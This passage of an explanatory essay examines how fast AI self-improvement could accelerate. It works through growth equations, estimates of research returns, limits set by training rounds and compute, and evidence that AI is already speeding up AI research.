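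A more serious objection from readers of the essay was that the first version of the new method would probably be inefficient, so it would work in a huge data centre long before it worked on a graphics card. One reader expected such a version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

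Evolution offers some support for this objection. Natural selection keeps only changes that help at the time, so if the brain's method has twenty important parts, each must have been useful when it appeared. An AI with the first twelve should then be able to do something. Another reader replied that engineers needn't add the parts in the order evolution did. Somebody who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is added. Byrnes himself answers that a half-finished brain-like AI might work, but would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so hardly anybody would notice it.

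Byrnes also asks people who expect gradual progress to name the obstacle that would slow development. Inefficiency is a plausible candidate. If the first version needs 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, closing that gap would take almost four years at the present pace of software progress in language models. Byrnes thinks efficiency gains would come more easily with a new method, partly because neuroscientists have already described the brain in great detail.

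His estimate of the hardware also looks low. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card of 2025. The comparison is rough, since a computer may not need a number for every connection, but the machine in the basement isn't possible until the memory it needs fits on its hardware.

The first premise is harder to defend now than when Byrnes wrote. In 2025 a mathematically trained reader of his essay complained that OpenAI's o3 model got more than 95% of non-trivial proofs wrong. If OpenAI's later claim about the Millennium Prize problem holds up, language models can go beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. That wouldn't show that a language model could run a company alone, but Byrnes says he could be wrong about their limits. If language models become superintelligent first,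 the takeoff would already have happened by the time brain-like AI suddenly arrived.

Even if all four premises are true, the takeoff might take longer than a night. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If the work divided perfectly, 100 million copies could do 30 person-years of research in a few seconds. But if the resulting design had to be trained from scratch, he estimates that would take another couple of weeks. For an overnight takeoff, the machine would have to go from human level to superintelligence within one training run, or improve without a new one.

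## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Bostrom's equation divides the effort put into improving an AI by the difficulty of improving it. Economists studied the same balance in human research long before anyone applied it to AI, and several groups have tried to measure it for AI research.

### The growth equation

Most of this work starts from one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is the quality of the AI software, t is time, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent r determines how the pace changes as the software gets better. When A doubles, dA/dt becomes 2ʳ times as large.

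If r is 1, software that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. This is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, software that is twice as good improves less than twice as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate fades. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In general, a doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one.

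Two of the cases of Bostrom's equation fit this form. Constant difficulty gives r = 1, and difficulty that rises in proportion to intelligence gives r = 0. The table compares three values of r, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 18 months | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 3.3-fold | 5-fold | 37 years |
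| 1 | The same | 4-fold | 8-fold | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 5.8-fold | 68-fold | 20 months |

As with Bostrom's equation, the cases are hard to tell apart at first.

### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research produces progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how later writers adapted it to AI. For research by people, the equation is

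dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people duplicate work and spend time coordinating.
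- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so its percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

With a team of fixed size, the exponent of A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress fades unless the team keeps growing.

Now suppose that AI can do all of the research as well as people can. The number of researchers is then the number of copies that the computers can run. If A measures efficiency, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many copies. This gives L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for running researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

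dA/dt = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is constant and the equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as fast, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if λ is smaller.

Chan and colleagues define r slightly differently, as λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β, so they lead to the same conclusion about whether progress speeds up or fades. The two versions are equal when β is 1, and Chan and colleagues use an average estimate of 1.01 for β.

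### An explosion worked through

Suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. The next takes 4.2 months, then 3, then 2.1, then 1.5, with each doubling taking 71% as long as the one before. There are infinitely many doublings, but their total length is finite:

6 / (1 − 0.71) = about 20.5 months

At that moment the graph of A has a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches by rising without limit. (If six months is instead the doubling time implied by the pace at the very start, the first doubling takes only about five months because the pace is already rising, and the asymptote comes after about 17 months.)

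For r = 1.5, A = (20.5 / m)², where m is the number of months left before the asymptote.

| Time left | Growth since the start | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5 months | None | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12-fold | 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 420-fold | 9 days |
| 1 week | 7,900-fold | 2 days |
| 1 day | 390,000-fold | 7 hours |
| 12 hours | 1.6-million-fold | 3.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 220-million-fold | 18 minutes |

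A has already doubled more than 20 times before the last 12 hours, which look like the overnight takeoff of the old stories. By then, AI has been doing all of its own research for over a year and a half. Anyone who could measure A would have seen it grow 12-fold in the first 14 months or so, and 420-fold by a month before the end.

The equation is also least believable on the last night. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. He compares an asymptote to the singularities in physics models, which show that a model must fail before that point and that something it leaves out must take over. A might level off near a physical or practical limit, as many exponential trends eventually do. Ord's main objection is that the equation also leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have checked models of this kind mostly against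 growth of a few percent a year, whereas the table ends with A doubling several times an hour.

Growth can also accelerate without reaching an asymptote. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log(A), in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every six months and A starts at 2, then A is 4 after six months, 16 after a year, 256 after 18 months and 65,536 after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. Modellers who make growth depend on a power of A rule out this pattern, since every r above 1 leads to an asymptote. Evidence that progress is accelerating would therefore not be evidence that it will reach infinity by a particular date.

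### Estimates from the history of research

We can estimate λ/β without knowing either number separately. In Jones's model, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only if research effort grows just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. That happens when

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

The returns to research effort are the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI software became four times as efficient while the number of researchers doubled, the returns would be 2. If the number of researchers had to grow 16-fold for the same gain, the returns would be 0.5.

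Ideas can get harder to find without r falling below 1, as computer chips show. Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, according to Bloom's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). That is only about four doublings in the number of researchers, while density doubled about 20 times over the same period, or roughly every two years. The returns to research effort were therefore about 5. This did not produce an explosion because human researchers, rather than the chips themselves, designed each new generation.

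Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this comparison to software. They compared the rate of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers in each. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, so r is probably above 1. They think that after full automation, AI could become dramatically more advanced within months without any new computing power. They also consider how the time needed to train new models could slow this down.

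Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more detailed estimate in 2025, also using historical data. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% probability ranges are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one of them lies entirely above 1.

To turn these estimates into a forecast, Chan and colleagues average the central values for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with the present doubling time for training efficiency, 4.5 months. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, AI software would be improving ten times as fast as today. The forecast covers the period after full automation and assumes that r stays the same and nothing else holds research back.

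If Chan and colleagues' equation held beyond that point, it would reach its asymptote less than two months later. They don't predict this, and they point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The uncertainty in r makes an enormous difference. This is how long efficiency would take to grow 1,000-fold if the first doubling took 4.5 months and β were 1:

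| Returns to research effort | Place among the estimates | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | Bottom of the widest range | 51 years |
| 0.73 | Bottom of another range | 10 years |
| 1 | Dividing line | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate | 2.2 years |
| 1.39 | Average of the three subfields | 18 months |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 10 months |
| 3.2 | Top of the highest range | 6 months |

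None of these times is close to overnight. Even if r were a million, the first doubling would take 4.5 months.

An overnight takeoff in this model therefore depends on a faster start, which Eth and Davidson expect because companies could run many copies of the AI. To fit the 20-month explosion into 12 hours, progress would have to be about 1,250 times faster from the beginning. In Jones's model, replacing every researcher with 10,000 copies would be enough if λ were at least 0.77. But all the copies would have to start at once, rather than take over the work gradually as AI improved. No field has increased its workforce 10,000-fold overnight, so there is no evidence about what λ would be.

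The average λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones introduced λ to describe how researchers get in one another's way, which should keep it at 1 or below. The estimate may be this high partly because computing power was growing at the same time, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from better equipment. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same ratio of λ to β, reaching ten times today's pace takes about 23 months instead of 17.

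There is also some evidence that AI systems hinder one another. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam looks at experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. He says that adding agents helps to solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The experiments used today's models, and better ones might work together better. Still, these results are a poor basis for assuming that a million copies would do anything like a million times as much research.

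### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates above apply to a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating. It defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that speeds up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stop growing. This could happen while people still do some of the research.

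To test for it, they multiply three numbers:

1. *How much research effort improves efficiency.* This is the same comparison of growth rates as before, but their measure of effort includes computing power as well as people. They estimate that both efficiency and effort roughly triple each year, so this number is 1.
2. *How much better AI increases research effort.* They measure AI by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so this is the percentage gain in research effort for each additional point.
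3. *How much efficiency improves AI.* They put this at 6.5, which means that doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. With the first and third numbers fixed, this requires the second to be at least 1/6.5, meaning each point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from around that time had not shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9%. Meeting the 15% threshold throughout would have required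 about a ninefold rise.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, partly because the engineers estimated it themselves. Speeding up engineers also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because much of the work is running experiments on expensive computers. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%.

However, 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If each of the first eight points had added 3%, each of the last eight would have needed to add about 15% to reach the same fourfold total. The loop could therefore have gone from far too weak to sustain itself in 2025 to strong enough in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

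The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It depends on efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 1.5-fold growth would raise it to about 42%. Chan and colleagues use a doubling every 4.5 months, which would put the threshold at about 9%, the same as the measured figure. The calculation suggests that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but one plausible change to its inputs could reverse that result.

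Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times stronger in the calculation above. Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from their own model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

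This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, and the average β of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use already allows for it. The chip industry had the same problem and still achieved returns of about 5. An explosion depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. We can't tell that from the rising cost of progress alone, because past costs are mostly for human researchers and extra computers. In a self-improvement loop, better software would provide the extra researchers without any hiring.

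### Why the data are weak

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much research effort goes into AI, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Chan and colleagues explain that a narrow definition of a subfield can leave out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, while a broad one can include people who contributed little. Either error distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grows at a different rate from the rest.

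Computing power causes a larger problem. It grew quickly alongside the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the improvements. Some improvements also work well only at a large scale. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains when developers train a model with a lot of compute. If the supply of chips stopped growing, such ideas might become rarer or less useful, and r would be lower than the historical record suggests.

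In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. If compute stops growing, AI stops improving, even if automated researchers keep finding better algorithms. But they also suggest a less worrying explanation for the historical pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute each year and had little reason to look for anything else.

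Experiments need computers as well. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. If computers can't run more experiments, a larger workforce may spend much of its time waiting. In a simple model where each input counts according to its share of the cost, suppose labour makes up a third of research effort and computing the rest. A thousand times as much labour with the same computers would then increase research effort only tenfold.

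According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow. Better algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same factor. But nobody knows whether experiments have to scale this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at making such predictions.

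Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that is good at improving only one part of a larger process. If that part uses half the compute needed to train a model, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two, so progress would seem to take off and then stall.

Some gaps in the data could make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They leave out later training and the tools that help a finished model do its work, both of which have contributed a great deal to AI progress. Companies could fill many of the gaps in the data by publishing how much of their research budget goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

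### Efficiency and intelligence

Since intelligence has no agreed unit, recent models use A for efficiency, which we can measure by counting operations. Ord points out that they therefore model an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. If software needs a thousandth of the computation it did before, a company can run 1,000 times as many copies on the same computers, but each copy is no cleverer.

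He thinks such a model may give a lower limit on what could happen, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of both. Chan and colleagues likewise note that a gain in intelligence could add more to research than the same gain in the number of copies, if numbers can't make up for a lack of genius. Progress could then be faster than the estimates of r suggest.

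The historical estimates also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the derivation. The derivation concerns the compute needed to run each copy of a model, which determines how many copies a company can run, but the data on r describe the compute needed to train a model. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues have to assume that research labour also grows in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

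An AI that gets better at AI research might not get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. A self-improvement loop needs only the narrow abilities, so progress could accelerate in work where a computer can quickly check the results, such as programming and mathematics, while continuing at its old pace elsewhere. This would not yet be a takeoff, though an AI that was very good at research might find new ways of learning that also improved its broad abilities.

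We can very roughly convert efficiency into capability with the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. If every doubling of training efficiency adds 4.5 points to the Capabilities Index, a thousandfold gain adds about 45. The best models have recently gained about 16 points a year, so 45 points is a little under three years of progress at the present pace. The 1.6-million-fold gain before the last night of the worked example would add about 93 points, or just under six years of progress. Nobody knows how many points separate a human-level AI from superintelligence. The takeoff in the example would end more than two weeks before the asymptote if the gap is 45 points, and at the start of the final night if it is 93.

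## How short could each round of improvement be?

The equation dA/dt = kAʳ treats self-improvement as continuous, with every gain in the software immediately speeding up the search for the next one. Real improvement comes in rounds. An AI has to find a better design, build and test it, and put the new system to work before the gain can speed up further improvement. Ord calls the length of one full round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

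He compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. A listener hardly notices steps that short, but a single step in AI development can last months.

### Adding up the rounds

For a graph to have a vertical asymptote, A must pass every finite level before some date. No single round can make A infinite, so infinitely many rounds would have to fit in before that date. This is possible if the rounds shrink fast enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter of a year, and so on, all of them together take two years. But if the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the rounds still shrink towards zero.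 The first twenty of these rounds take 3.6 years, and the first million take about 14.

Ord turns this into a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, the graph of A has an asymptote exactly when both of these are true:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time;
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, which is an extraordinarily large gain, but the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first. There is no asymptote. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, and this tiny difference in timing produces one. (An asymptote need not come soon. If the first round in that example took a year, the asymptote would arrive after about a century.)

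The best-known example of shrinking rounds goes back to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of doubling the speed of computer chips, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs on chips that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. The twelfth doubling would have to take less than nine hours, including the time to design, make and install the new chips.

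Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slower model. He started with computing costs that halve every four years and assumed that the halving time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

where c is the size of the whole community of computer scientists, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Both c and x start at 1, and the number 0.1733 makes costs halve every four years while c stays at 1. Cheaper computers buy more artificial scientists, who make computers cheaper still.

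If a year's spending at the starting prices would buy the equivalent of the entire human community (R = 1), c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mark the point where the equations break down, so he estimated only that growth would be "at least 100" times in 11 years. He also allowed about ten years to go from the first human-level machine to ten thousand of them. His takeoff would therefore last around two decades, which would be soft by Vinge's definition.

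### A floor under the rounds

If no round in the simplified model could be shorter than the three months a chip spends in the factory, the first four rounds would keep their lengths and every later one would take three months. Twenty doublings would then take seven years and nine months instead of just under four years. Any minimum length, even one second, would remove the asymptote, because only finitely many rounds could happen before any given date.

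Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After six rounds, or 18 months, A has grown two-million-fold. Its doubling time keeps falling even though the rounds never get shorter, which is why Ord warns against using doubling time as a substitute for generation time.

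Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still multiplies A by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but far faster than in the first phase.
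4. The improvements run out, and A levels off.

For example, suppose each round doubles A, the first takes 4.5 months, and each later round is 10% shorter, but none can take less than a month. The rounds reach this floor after 15 doublings, or about three years. Until then, A grows exactly as it would without the floor. Without the floor, A would approach infinity over the next nine months or so, whereas with it A doubles nine more times in that period, a gain of roughly 500-fold.

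Self-improvement could still be fast even if each round has a minimum length. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without any explosion, would bring a decade of progress every year, which he thinks could be dangerous.

### How long the real loops take

AI can help to improve AI in several ways, and their rounds have very different lengths.

| What improves | Time for one round | What limits repeated rounds |
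|---|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its instructions, tools and notes | Seconds to hours | The ability of the model itself |
| An existing model, through further training | Days to weeks | What the model can still learn |
| A new model, through a large training run | Three months or more | Training methods, data and chips |
| Chips | Years | The method of making chips |
| Methods of making chips | A decade or more | Physics and engineering |

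The last row includes inventing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips. Ord expects such a round to take decades. The two hardware loops may also slow as they grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

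Only the top row has rounds short enough that many would easily fit into one night. The software around a model, often called a scaffold, determines how the model splits up a job, when it runs a program and how it checks the result. A model can rewrite its own scaffold in minutes and start using the new version at once. But Ord doubts that this would improve the AI very much, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and the model inside stays the same.

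Suppose the first rewrite makes the system 20% more productive, the second 10%, the third 5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Even infinitely many rewrites would make it only about 46% more productive. This loop could meet the first condition of Ord's theorem, because its rounds are very short, but it would fail the second. The slower loops have more room for improvement, but their rounds take too long.

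The loops can also work together. A new model would give the scaffold loop more room for improvement, and the scaffold might then advance quickly for a few days before stalling again. Over several years, the pace would still depend mainly on how often new models arrived.

### Twenty doublings in one night

Twenty doublings make a system about a million times more efficient. If each round brings one doubling, a round can last at most 36 minutes for all twenty to fit into a 12-hour night. With weekly rounds, the twenty doublings take 20 weeks, and with three-month rounds, they take five years.

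The gain per round could be smaller or much larger than this. The table shows what it would take to reach the same total.

| Gain in each round | Rounds needed | Longest round that fits in one night | Total with weekly rounds | Total with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | 5 minutes | 2.8 years | 36.5 years |
| 2-fold | 20 | 36 minutes | 20 weeks | 5 years |
| 4-fold | 10 | 72 minutes | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
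| 32-fold | 4 | 3 hours | 4 weeks | 1 year |
| 1,024-fold | 2 | 6 hours | 2 weeks | 6 months |

Larger gains per round shorten the takeoff a great deal, but it still takes at least one round. If the machine needs a new three-month training run, it can't take off overnight, even if that run makes it a million times better. The one exception would be a run like the one Byrnes imagines for brain-like AI, if the AI went from below human level to superintelligence in the final hours.

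*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit with a different model, which includes a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease. When this number is above 1, each small improvement leads to further improvements that more than make up for the rising difficulty of research. If it is 2, the extra progress from one improvement can at most double in each development cycle, however many researchers or chips the company adds. For that extra progress to double every 36 minutes with a three-month cycle, the number would need about 1,100 digits.

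### Shorter training runs

Developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that runs of more than 14 or 15 months make no economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake them. Epoch AI later put the limit at about nine months. Training times for leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected them to reach that limit around 2027.

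The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would favour shorter training runs. Suppose a company wants the best model by a fixed date and has to choose its chips and methods when the run starts. Starting later gives it better chips and methods but less time to use them. If chips and methods together improve exponentially at a rate g, the best run length is 1/g. When progress becomes ten times faster, a nine-month run should shrink to about 27 days. It would shrink to 12 hours only if progress were already about 550 times faster than today, so this effect can't explain how progress would get that fast.

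Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that deliberately speed up the training of their successors. A company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. But to cut a three-month run to 36 minutes, its training would need to become about 3,650 times more efficient. That is nearly 12 doublings, or about four and a half years of progress at the present pace, and the resulting model would be no more capable than before. A company could also shorten the run by using more chips, if it had them and the training divided well among them. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually.

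Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would delay an explosion. Its central guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because one doubling goes into making training twice as fast, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, it would require two.

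That calculation assumes companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. The note also models a more sudden start, in which AI takes over all AI research while software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the time from full automation until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
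|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row also starts with a faster pace of improvement than the others, and the note calls such values very extreme. Even with those values and no retraining, the explosion takes almost six weeks. The note concludes that if training runs still take about three months when the explosion begins, it is unlikely to last less than ten months unless other kinds of improvement turn out to be large.

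Some evidence suggests that AI can already speed up training, though only slightly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

### Improving one model without starting again

A machine might avoid the three-month run by improving an existing model. Forethought says that better instructions, better use of tools, more efficient ways to run the model and perhaps further training could take effect almost at once, and thinks these changes could allow a very fast takeoff.

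Some of these methods have an obvious limit. For example, storing a model's internal numbers less precisely makes it cheaper to run. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 lets four times as many copies fit into the same memory. Cutting to a single bit would allow 16 times as many, but the model would probably lose much of its ability long before that. A million-fold gain would need many other improvements that don't depend on this one.

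The cost of running models has nevertheless fallen very quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold each year, depending on the task. Better chips account for part of the fall, and software for a substantial share. But developers achieved some of the savings by training smaller models to do what had required larger ones, so we can't infer from the estimate how much they could have saved without new training.

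Further training can change the model itself, and it works fastest where a computer can check the results. This is true of some AI research, since an AI can often test a change to a program quickly. Chan and colleagues expect progress in subjects such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

An AI could also learn continuously while it works, as people do, rather than in distinct rounds. Each new skill could then help with the next task straight away. This wouldn't remove the delay, and Ord finds that growth in a continuous model has no asymptote either if improvements take a fixed time to take effect.

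Extra training also has less effect on a model that has already had a lot of it. If a model took 100 days to train, another 12 hours on the same chips adds only 0.5% to the total. To match the effect of the first 100 days in one night, the new training would have to be 200 times as efficient as the old. People learn from far less text than language models do, so more efficient learning is possible. A more efficient training method would give an AI its best chance of improving greatly in one night, but the AI would first have to find the method and confirm that it worked.

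### Do experiments need ever more computing?

A shortage of computers for experiments would matter much less if careful thinking could replace most of the tests. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far it can by estimating σ (sigma), which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will increase its computing per researcher by σ%. Researchers and computing can largely replace each other when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1 each needs the other, so a shortage of computing limits what any number of researchers can do.

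Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. They combined staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and estimates of how much computing each company used to train its models. They then looked at how the balance between computing and staff changed as their relative prices changed, and got two very different answers:

- In the first model, research depends on the total amount of computing. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so researchers can replace computing quite easily.
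- In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing. The estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The theory doesn't allow a value below zero. The results differ because the price of computing fell steeply compared with wages, while the leading models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive.

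The difference matters a lot for a takeoff. Suppose researchers and computing start out equally important, and a company suddenly has 10,000 times as many researchers but no more chips. Whitfill and Wu's equations give the following growth in total research effort.

| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3,200-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only up to a limit. A software explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

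The evidence for the pessimistic estimate is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments, which is central to the second model, hardly changes in their data. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the real share varied. But they also find a problem with the optimistic model. If it were correct, accounting for the size of the leading AI models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it a great deal. The study therefore doesn't rule out either model.

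Cunningham and colleagues point out that people could also delay a round if AI can do only some parts of the research. If each new design had to wait a day for a human decision, each round would take at least a day, however quickly the AI did its part.

Smaller experiments would be the most direct way to save both computing and time. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth the size of a full training run, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an explosion is possible, because experiments still grow along with the leading models. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small tests.

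An overnight takeoff would require the AI to be very good at choosing designs from small tests. In a 36-minute round, all the chips that normally spend three months on a training run could do only 1/3,650 of that run. That computation would have to cover every experiment in the round, as well as any new training. If the AI chose the right design 90% of the time, it would have only a 12% chance of getting 20 rounds in a row right. It could go back and correct mistakes, but each correction would take up more of the night.

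## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, though outsiders can't check by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because it was using AI to help do the research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Until METR published its report on 5 November, most of the evidence had come from the companies themselves.

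### Anthropic's own figures

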